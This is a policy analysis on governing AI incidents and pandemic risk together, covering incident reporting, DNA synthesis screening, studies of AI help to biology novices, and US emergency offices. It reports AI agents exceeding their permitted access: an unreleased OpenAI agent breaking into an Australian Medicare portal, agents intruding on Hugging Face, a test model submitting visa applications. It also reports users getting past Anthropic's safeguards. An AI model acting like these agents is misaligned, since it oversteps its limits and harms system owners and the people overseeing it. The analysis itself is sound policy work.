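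*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing. Fewer than 30 percent of them had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The Medicare breach under a health-style rule

An Australian case shows what these gaps can lead to. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

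OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. The company emailed Australia on 10 September, using an address where the public can report security flaws. It wrote that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

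If the countries involved had been bound by a rule modelled on the health regulations, with developers in the position of hospitals, OpenAI would have told a national authority on 12 August. The authority would have had 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to notify an international body, which would then have alerted Australia by about 15 August, 26 days before it actually found out.

The authority would first have had to decide whether the breach was serious enough to report. Services Australia rated its impact as low, and nobody restricted travel or trade because of it. But the breach was unusual and had already crossed a border. OpenAI agents also reached data on at least four other Australian government websites. The breach would have met two of the four criteria, which is enough to require notification even though officials considered it minor.

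Probably none of the AI laws would have required a report. The breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so it seems to fall outside California's definition. The EU code may not have applied to a breach in Australia by a model that OpenAI had not released. If it did, the five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

A rule modelled on disease notification would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, during which OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It would have helped in Australia, because staff monitoring a focal point around the clock would not have left the email unread for a day and a half.

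OpenAI waited another 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The health rules' open-ended assessment allows the same kind of delay. Kwon now thinks it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. A deadline for reporting AI incidents should therefore run from when a company has good reason to suspect one, with a fuller report to follow.

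Copying the health rules word for word would also give the duty to report to the wrong government. Under the Regulations, each state reports events in its own territory, which makes sense for disease because patients and the doctors who treat them are usually in the same country. The Medicare portal was in Australia, but the Australian government knew nothing about the breach, and a company in San Francisco had the evidence. The duty has to fall on the developer and its home country, in this case the United States, which has no federal reporting law.

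### Definitions and detection

Notification works only if people in different places agree on what to report. WHO publishes case definitions for the four listed diseases, so laboratories in Peru and Norway can apply the same standard. AI incidents have no equivalent standard. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident by consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights, which might exclude an intrusion that did no measurable damage.

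The lack of agreed definitions is mostly a temporary gap, since governments could agree on them within a few years if they wanted to. However, a list of named AI incidents would probably go out of date much faster than the list of four diseases, because new models can fail in new ways. The four questions would be easier to borrow, because officials can decide that an event is unusual and could spread without knowing exactly what caused it. The Regulations are meant to deal with unknown diseases in this way.

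Disease detection is harder to copy for AI incidents. Sick people go to doctors whether or not their government wants to know about an outbreak, so outsiders can often learn of it from hospitals, relatives or local news. An AI agent that reads some files and leaves may go unnoticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

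Most of the evidence is in the developers' own records. OpenAI said in October that it was using about 7,000 specialized chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. By then it had notified more than 100 organizations around the world. No outside body could run such a search without the company's data and a large computing budget.

This difference seems likely to last, but it has exceptions. Hugging Face found the July intrusion into its systems before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's agents. Employees can also report what they see, and SB 53 protects some of them against retaliation and requires California to accept incident reports from the public. An AI regulator could follow up such tips as WHO follows up local news. But to replace what hospitals report about disease, it would need a right to inspect developers' records, which no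 health agency needs to notice that people are ill.

### Willingness to report and the US–China channel

The reference article *International Health Regulations* notes that governments sometimes keep quiet about outbreaks because they expect other countries to restrict travel and trade. AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, since a report can alarm customers and lead to lawsuits. States that see AI as a contest with a rival have a further reason, because a full account of an AI break-in could show the rival what an unreleased model can do and how to repeat the attack. Disease reporting differs here, since a viral genome helps every country make a test.

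The United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other of AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for this purpose. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

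Neither the US nor China gave a starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

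The two presidents met again in Shenzhen a week later. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported at the time that the details of the channel were due to be settled within days. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the presidents had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and presented this as a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

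A working communication line between the American and Chinese governments would still be of little use if the governments were uninformed. Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries do not currently provide the necessary information. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has much broader powers over companies, but it has divided the supervision of AI among several bodies and has no specialized agency for testing it. By contrast, when Chinese officials finally reported the pneumonia in Wuhan, they could draw on hospitals and laboratories that already had to report to them.

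The channel also does not settle what a government gets in return for sharing information, a question that has delayed the pandemic treaty. Poorer countries want to know what they will receive for sharing a pathogen, and a government that admits to an AI incident may reasonably ask the same. The two sides could start with information that helps the recipient more than it exposes the sender, such as which systems an AI agent attacked and how to recognize the agent.

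### The complaint that the health model is weak

The rules recommended here failed visibly in 2020, and they had failed before. The article *International Health Regulations* summarizes seven reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. The reviews attributed the slow response partly to countries' poor compliance, and agreed that countries could not be relied on to assess their own capacities. Amendments have since made the Regulations somewhat stronger, but the United States has rejected them, and the treaty meant to fill the remaining gaps has stalled.

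This is a serious argument against an AI treaty that relies on states to report their own failures. Such a treaty would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because AI incidents are easier to hide than epidemics and reveal more to rivals. The argument also weakens the case for putting both risks under WHO, which already struggles to persuade governments to report disease.

The complaint is weaker within a single country. A state can ignore WHO, but a company that breaks a reporting law can be inspected and fined. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a firm like OpenAI. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers can therefore adopt the health rules' early warning and short deadlines and add the enforcement that WHO has never had.

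Disease reports and AI incident reports should still go to different offices, since few people can interpret both. But if a model helped someone make a pathogen, both offices would need to know immediately. Health officials could then look for cases while the AI regulator checked whether the model had helped anyone else.

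## Screening synthetic DNA, and AI that assists biology

A pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI model would be a failure of AI safeguards as well as a public health emergency. The case for governing AI and pandemic risk separately is weakest here, because AI developers, biotechnology companies and health agencies would each see part of what was happening. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are outside the AI industry, but they are one of the best places to stop such a plan.

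### How suppliers check an order

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. This has sped up vaccine development and lets small teams do work that once required a major institution. It could also let someone obtain the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen without getting into a laboratory that stores the pathogen.

Suppliers that screen their orders use software to compare the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff also confirm that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the product. Suppliers can still fill an order that matches a sequence of concern, since vaccine developers need some of these sequences. They can also keep records so that investigators can trace an order that passed both checks.

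Kaelber, a bioengineer writing in the security magazine War on the Rocks, explains that DNA is the right item to check because it is the only supply that points to a particular type of virus. The other supplies needed to grow a virus are used routinely in medicine and industry around the world, so an inspector could not guess their purpose from an invoice. By checking the DNA, a supplier can look for a specific danger without knowing much else about the customer's work.

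The industry began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. In 2009, leading suppliers formed a consortium with common screening rules. But in a voluntary system, companies that screen compete with companies that save money by not screening, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

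*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the screening goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It concedes that advances in AI and biotechnology could make screening less robust than it had hoped, and says it would then give screening lower priority.

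### The June letter and the unfinished bills

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking U.S. lawmakers to make screening mandatory. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which co-organised the letter.

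The signatories want the law to cover DNA orders and the machines that make DNA, and to require suppliers to keep records. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), describes the evidence on how AI affects present biological threats as "genuinely mixed", and its case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

Semafor reported the letter as a call by AI executives for laws to prevent AI being used to create bioweapons. That is its purpose, but the laws would regulate DNA suppliers and equipment makers, and would cost the executives' own companies almost nothing. The request is still reasonable, because screening would help even against an attacker who used no AI. However, legislators should not treat it as a substitute for duties on AI developers.

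The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years. Suppliers would have to check orders against an official list and verify customers, and auditors posing as attackers would test them at random intervals. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews.

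The sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy. Their bill would also start a 90-day review of federal biosecurity powers, which would consider whether to move some of them to a single body. The review's described scope does not mention AI, although the review would be a natural time to decide who is responsible when a biological danger begins with an AI model.

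By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. A companion, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). A much weaker bill had gone further. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* would support voluntary standards "without regulation", and BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) records that it went to the Senate on 21 July. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

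The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

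The U.S. DNA screening policy has the same gap as the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, because it reaches only people who take federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. The non-profit wants Congress to merge the two stronger bills and pass the result early in 2027. A later president could also revise or withdraw the policy, which would be harder to do with a law.

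An American screening law would benefit other countries even if they passed none of their own. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Because of the size of that market, a treaty is less urgent for screening than for sharing pathogen samples.

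### What AI adds in a real laboratory

How much AI changes the danger depends on whether it helps people do things they otherwise could not. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

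The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, without using a dangerous one. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

So few people succeeded that the trial provided little information about the size of any effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely. The team had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a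 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

The rest of the data provide some evidence of a modest benefit. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests people learn some manual skills better by watching than by reading instructions.

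The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few who succeeded had not shown that they could complete a real project. But the models tested are now more than a year old, so the result may understate how much current models can help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, funded the trial. Neither had authority over the design, and their interests probably differed.

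### Why computer-based tests look more alarming

AI made far more difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

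Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favored the novices. The participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gain. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

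The two studies used models from the same period, and their results fit together if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than manual skill. How much that matters for the overall danger depends on who gains the knowledge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of would-be attackers can plan a project and 5 percent of those can also do the laboratory work. The share who can do both is

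0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent

If AI raises the first figure to 40 percent and the newcomers are as skilled in the laboratory as the original planners, the share rises fourfold, to 2 percent. If only 1 percent of the newcomers can do the laboratory work, it is

(0.10 × 0.05) + (0.30 × 0.01) = 0.8 percent

That is a 1.6-fold increase, although AI made planning easier by the same amount in both cases. A test of knowledge alone cannot distinguish between the two cases.

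*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) mainly argues that researchers should study the whole chain from intention to harm, including access to materials, skills and laboratories. It reviewed the studies available in 2024 and found that those comparing AI with the internet had reported no statistically significant benefit from AI, apart from a minor one of unclear significance reported by Anthropic. It concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date because Zhang and colleagues have since measured a large effect on one part of the chain, but Hong's trial shows why researchers should still study the whole chain.

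### The five cases Anthropic reported

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid which country they were in while asking its Claude models for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for U.S. legislators, notes that Anthropic described the users as "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm.

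Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, called the revelations concerning, but other experts, including Drew Endy and Angela Rasmussen, thought Amodei was exaggerating the danger. The users got past Anthropic's safeguards, which is a real failure, but scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models would have to hide their location even for harmless work. Anthropic also chose to publish these five cases, so they cannot show how common such attempts are.

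These cases are hard to judge partly because Anthropic could see so little. An AI company knows what a user asked but usually not what happens in the user's laboratory. A DNA supplier knows what a customer ordered and for which institution, but not what advice the customer received. Together they might tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker more reliably than either could alone.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose one customer in a million is an attacker, and a check flags 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million customers, the check would probably flag the attacker, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, too many for investigators to follow up. Only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also had to flag a customer, about 100 innocent people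 would remain, few enough to follow up, and roughly one flag in 120 would be correct.

Requiring both flags would also catch fewer attackers, 81 percent instead of 90. The checks may not be independent either, since someone who lies convincingly to one company may do the same to another. Honest scientists would have good reason to object if companies pooled their conversations and purchases without strict limits. A law could let companies share information only about flagged cases, and only with a designated authority.

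Joshua and colleagues, citing work by RAND, favour combining warning signs from several parts of the biological supply chain. They also want better ways to report these signs to the police. This is an argument for layered safeguards, where any one can fail without the whole defence failing.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can see | Main gap in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking advice | AI developer | The user's questions | Nobody watches a published model that runs on a private computer |
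| Buying DNA | Supplier | The order and the customer | No law makes every supplier screen |
| Laboratory work | The institution | What its staff are doing | Some private laboratories need no outside permission |
| First illnesses | Doctors and health agencies | Symptoms and test results | The harm has begun |

### Known viruses, bird flu and specialised tools

Public health agencies handle the last of these stages whatever caused the illness, and Kaelber regards that as the core of the defence. AI tools can already outperform experts at some design tasks, but they cannot invent a virus unlike anything in nature. In one Stanford experiment, every working virus that an AI model designed was at least 92 percent identical to an existing one. An AI-designed virus would therefore probably resemble something doctors already know how to study. On this view, governments should mainly improve their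 ability to fight known viruses and add a few measures specific to AI.

The argument is persuasive for detection and hospital care, but less so for vaccines. A virus can closely resemble a known one but differ in the features that an existing vaccine or drug targets. Kaelber accepts that AI can help people evade drugs. Health agencies would at least start with relevant knowledge, which they would lack against a virus designed from scratch.

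Pickover reports in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* that Imperial College researchers Barclay and Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist, doubt that the next pandemic will involve AI and consider H5N1 bird flu the more pressing danger. Farmers have culled 400 million chickens in four years because of the virus, which has also spread to American dairy cattle and mink. Ferguson thinks that an AI-made virus is highly unlikely to cause human extinction and that the current risks of rapid AI progress lie mostly outside biology. Both researchers expect the technology to become easier to misuse.

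They are probably right about which source is more likely in the next few years. Engineered pathogens still deserve attention because they could be more severe, and governments need much the same hospitals, disease surveillance and vaccine factories for both.

Their position matters more for rules on AI itself. Barclay warns that total bans on work with viruses would mostly hinder well-intentioned scientists, since the same knowledge helps both attackers and vaccine developers. Kaelber adds that slowing the development of the most advanced chatbots would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised models built with a fraction of the resources. Peppin and colleagues also recommend paying more attention to models made specifically for biology.

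Current American policy leaves those tools largely unregulated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation of concern, and that the November screening policy places duties on suppliers and buyers rather than on AI developers. This approach is defensible while physical production remains the harder step, but it relies heavily on screening, and advocates of screening are unsure how long it will remain effective.

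### Chips as a bottleneck for AI

AI also has a supply bottleneck. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make, and governments already restrict their export. Chips might therefore offer a point of control for AI, as DNA orders do for biology, though the comparison may not hold.

Chip makers and data-centre operators can verify customers, keep records and report unusual purchases, just as DNA suppliers can, but they have no equivalent of sequence screening. A DNA order shows what the customer wants to make, whereas an order for 10,000 chips shows only that the customer wants a lot of computing power. A DNA printer can refuse a job because the requested sequence is on a list, but an AI chip performs much the same arithmetic whether the model is learning to read X-rays or to break into computers, so its work could not be screened in the same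 way. Chip controls therefore limit how much AI a customer can train but do little to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

The chip bottleneck also widens every year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling annually, as Cunningham and colleagues found it roughly had, a result that takes 10,000 chips today will take this many in three years:

10,000 / 3³ ≈ 370

If the hardware needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit set today would, after about three years, miss developers who could reach the same capability with a thirtieth of the hardware. Better techniques also weaken DNA screening, but a given virus's genome stays about the same length.

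The two bottlenecks differ even more in when they apply. Anyone who wants to make a virus from synthetic DNA needs the DNA, so suppliers have a chance to stop each attempt. The supply of chips limits developers mainly while they train a model. Running the finished model takes far less computing power, and many people can use copies of it without anyone training it again.

### Published genomes and published weights

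Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and no government could now remove them from every hard drive. Open-weight models cannot be recalled after publication either, so the last reliable chance to control a genome or a model is before it is published.

Biologists have lived with published viral genomes for decades, but their experience may not apply to all open-weight models. An attacker must still turn a genome into a physical virus, which leaves room for screening after publication. Open-weight models that give biological advice have the same protection, because whoever follows the advice must still obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work.

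There is no such second chance to stop an attack on computers by a published model, because the model runs on hardware that its user already owns. A government could therefore reasonably accept the publication of a model with some biological knowledge while DNA screening works well, but oppose publishing one with comparable skill in cyberattacks. If screening became less effective, the government would need to reconsider accepting the biological model, so the officials who decide on model releases need to know how well DNA suppliers perform in tests of their screening.

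### One laboratory for both fields

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is a joint institution for this overlap. Such an institution is useful because computer-based tests and laboratory work gave very different results in the trials. Assessing how dangerous a new model is therefore requires both kinds of test, and so both virologists and people who know how to get the most out of AI models.

Speed is another reason. Hong's team finished its trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models. A permanent laboratory with trained staff and agreed procedures could repeat such a trial more often, and its results would be easier to compare across generations of models. It could also test whether screening software recognises AI-designed sequences, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants NIST to do in the United States.

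But a laboratory cannot stop a company from releasing a model or shipping a DNA order. Its work makes the public safer only if developers let it examine models before release and a regulator can act on what it finds. Its staff would also lack the expertise for much of AI governance. A virologist can judge a model's laboratory advice but has no special insight into why AI agents break out of a sandbox.

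### What needs joint rules

The overlap first justifies shared definitions of what is dangerous. AI developers decide which biological requests to block, and DNA suppliers decide which sequences to flag. If their definitions differ, a supplier may ship a sequence even though a developer would block requests about it. A common list, kept by people with access to confidential evidence, would remove some of those gaps. Part of the list would have to stay secret, because a complete public list of the worst dangers could help the people it is meant to stop.

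An AI developer that finds a user seeking help with a pathogen and a DNA supplier that finds a suspicious order should also report to the same authority, within similar deadlines. Under the November policy, flagged DNA orders already go to federal authorities such as the FBI, and Congress could require AI companies to report to them as well.

Most other rules can stay separate even within the overlap, because DNA suppliers do not need to know how to secure model weights and AI developers do not need rules for shipping genetic material. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, has one part on developers' duties and another on helping society withstand biological and cyber threats. The second part would strengthen defences that governments need against natural pandemics anyway.

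This leaves open how to govern loss of control. DNA screening works because an attacker has to buy something physical and, for now, needs a skilled person to use it. Kaelber thinks the same obstacle would stop a rogue AI agent from obtaining a virus without people noticing, though automated laboratories may weaken that obstacle in the 2030s. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a network connection and a password, so even excellent DNA screening would not prepare a government for them.

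## Emergency offices and laws that cover every catastrophe

If safeguards, inspections and DNA screening fail, someone in government has to take charge. A country could make one emergency body responsible for both pandemics and AI, or set up a separate body for each. The United States has tried parts of both approaches since 2022.

### Wasil's plan to copy the pandemic office

In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the policy researcher Akash Wasil proposes that the U.S. government plan for AI emergencies much as it planned for pandemics. His model is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in the White House after COVID-19. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, directed federal agencies to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but Wasil points out that it did not specify what officials should do if a test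 found one. It was also unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for handling loss of control.

He would copy five features of the pandemic office:

- Broad threat assessment: the office covers pandemics and "other biological threats", so someone is responsible for dangers that no other agency handles.
- Coordination: it clarifies which agency does what.
- International cooperation: it advises on working with other countries.
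- Drills: it runs exercises before an emergency happens.
- Access to the president: it is the president's principal adviser on pandemic preparedness.

Wasil suggests two drills. In one, a whistleblower reveals how to get a widely available model to develop a new biological weapon, and officials have little time before the method spreads. In the other, an AI system begins to automate AI research and soon produces systems that existing safeguards cannot control. Health officials would be essential in the first drill but would have little to do in the second.

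He concedes several differences. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models, and the most worrying AI systems may not exist yet. Dangerous biological research takes place in regulated facilities, he writes, while AI comes from companies with a "move fast and break things" culture. He overstates this contrast, since some private American laboratories can do such research without outside permission. Pandemic threats all involve biological agents, whereas AI threats range from terrorists misusing a chatbot to systems that escape control.

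The variety of AI threats affects whom an AI office would need to hire, but none of the differences undermines the five features. Officials can rehearse who calls whom without understanding how a model works internally. The features do depend on a staffed office and a president who wants its advice.

### An office that lost its staff

Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) described the White House pandemic office as permanent. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a surgeon and retired Air Force general. Nikki Romanik, who led the office with him, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it had more than 20 experts under President Biden. They coordinated domestic responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu and mapped government spending on vaccines, tests and treatments. The Trump administration inherited six staff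 members, all of whom had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July, leaving no senior White House official responsible for pandemics.

The office has partly revived. SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports that it had two employees in July 2026, down from 15 in 2024. The New Republic's *Trump's Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* reports only one, Sara Brenner, who was appointed that month, and says her colleague Rachel Idowu is at the National Security Council. A former official said that nobody could run the office as "an army of one".

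In mid-November, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director. Later that month she became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Even if she keeps both posts, she will have little time for pandemic planning.

These events show that the office's closeness to the president, which Wasil saw as a strength, also made it easy to abandon, but not that the office was badly designed for an emergency. Congress can require an office to exist, but it has much less control over whether a president fills its posts or listens to the people in them.

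It is harder to say how much the country lost. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) finds that American money for the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks. It also says that the consequences of the restructuring since 2025, which included abolishing the foreign aid agency USAID, are unknown. Money can evidently reach an outbreak without a strong coordinating office. But such an office is supposed to deal with disagreements between agencies and gaps in supplies, which may only become visible in a larger crisis. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urges Trump to restore the White House's capacity before one arrives.

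An AI office could be better protected if most of its staff belonged to an established agency with its own budget and only a few worked in the White House. The agency staff would probably reach the president more slowly, but would be more likely to still be in place when something went wrong.

### One law for every catastrophe

Congress has also tried an all-hazards approach, which plans for many kinds of disaster through shared functions such as warning, command and supply. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. It covers events that could seriously set back human civilization, such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies.

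The act gives the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) three main duties. They must assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years. They must also add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe to federal emergency plans, and then test it in a national exercise. The act gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous experiment or training run, so it deals mostly with what happens after prevention has failed.

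Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), and chose AI as the emerging technology to examine. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They described AI largely as something that could worsen other catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear war, but said it could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure or reduce people's control over their future. They assessed natural and engineered pandemics together.

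The assessment recommends detailed plans where the evidence supports them, and more flexible plans where research cannot remove the uncertainty. A single study can therefore treat two hazards differently. A team that studies both can also notice much more easily when one worsens the other.

The timetable is less suitable for AI. RAND published its report about ten months after the legal deadline, and the next one is not due until the 2030s. A ten-year interval makes sense for supervolcanoes, but AI companies now release several generations of models in a year. Congress could keep the joint assessment and require more frequent updates on AI.

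Another difficulty is that the 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register scored pandemics but had no separate score for AI. It gave a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years and the highest of five impact ratings. It listed AI only as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens society. Other entries, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, cover some of the harm AI might do. This works reasonably well for hospitals and power companies, which need to prepare for an attack whoever or whatever carries it out, but less well for ministers deciding what to spend on AI safety, who have no figure to compare with the one for pandemics.

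Rumtin Sepasspour treats all-hazards policy for global catastrophic risk as a complement to work on individual hazards. S. 501, a Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki, takes a narrower approach. It would require the health secretary to write a strategy against misuse of AI that threatens public health, and to identify gaps in the country's ability to respond. The health department would then be responsible for the overlap between AI and pandemic risk, but not for AI agents that break into computers.

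### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has since handled AI separately. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, they committed their companies to stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports, but nobody can enforce it in court.

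Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other leaders as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defense official and the head of the federal personnel office.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. The period ends around 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will write a report for the Force on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. The administration has thus put the biological side of AI under its AI body, while its pandemic office has almost no staff.

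At its first meeting, the Force also agreed to develop a way for AI companies to warn the government early about break-ins and jailbreaks, and to set up a committee of law enforcement and consumer protection agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) connects this warning with an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications.

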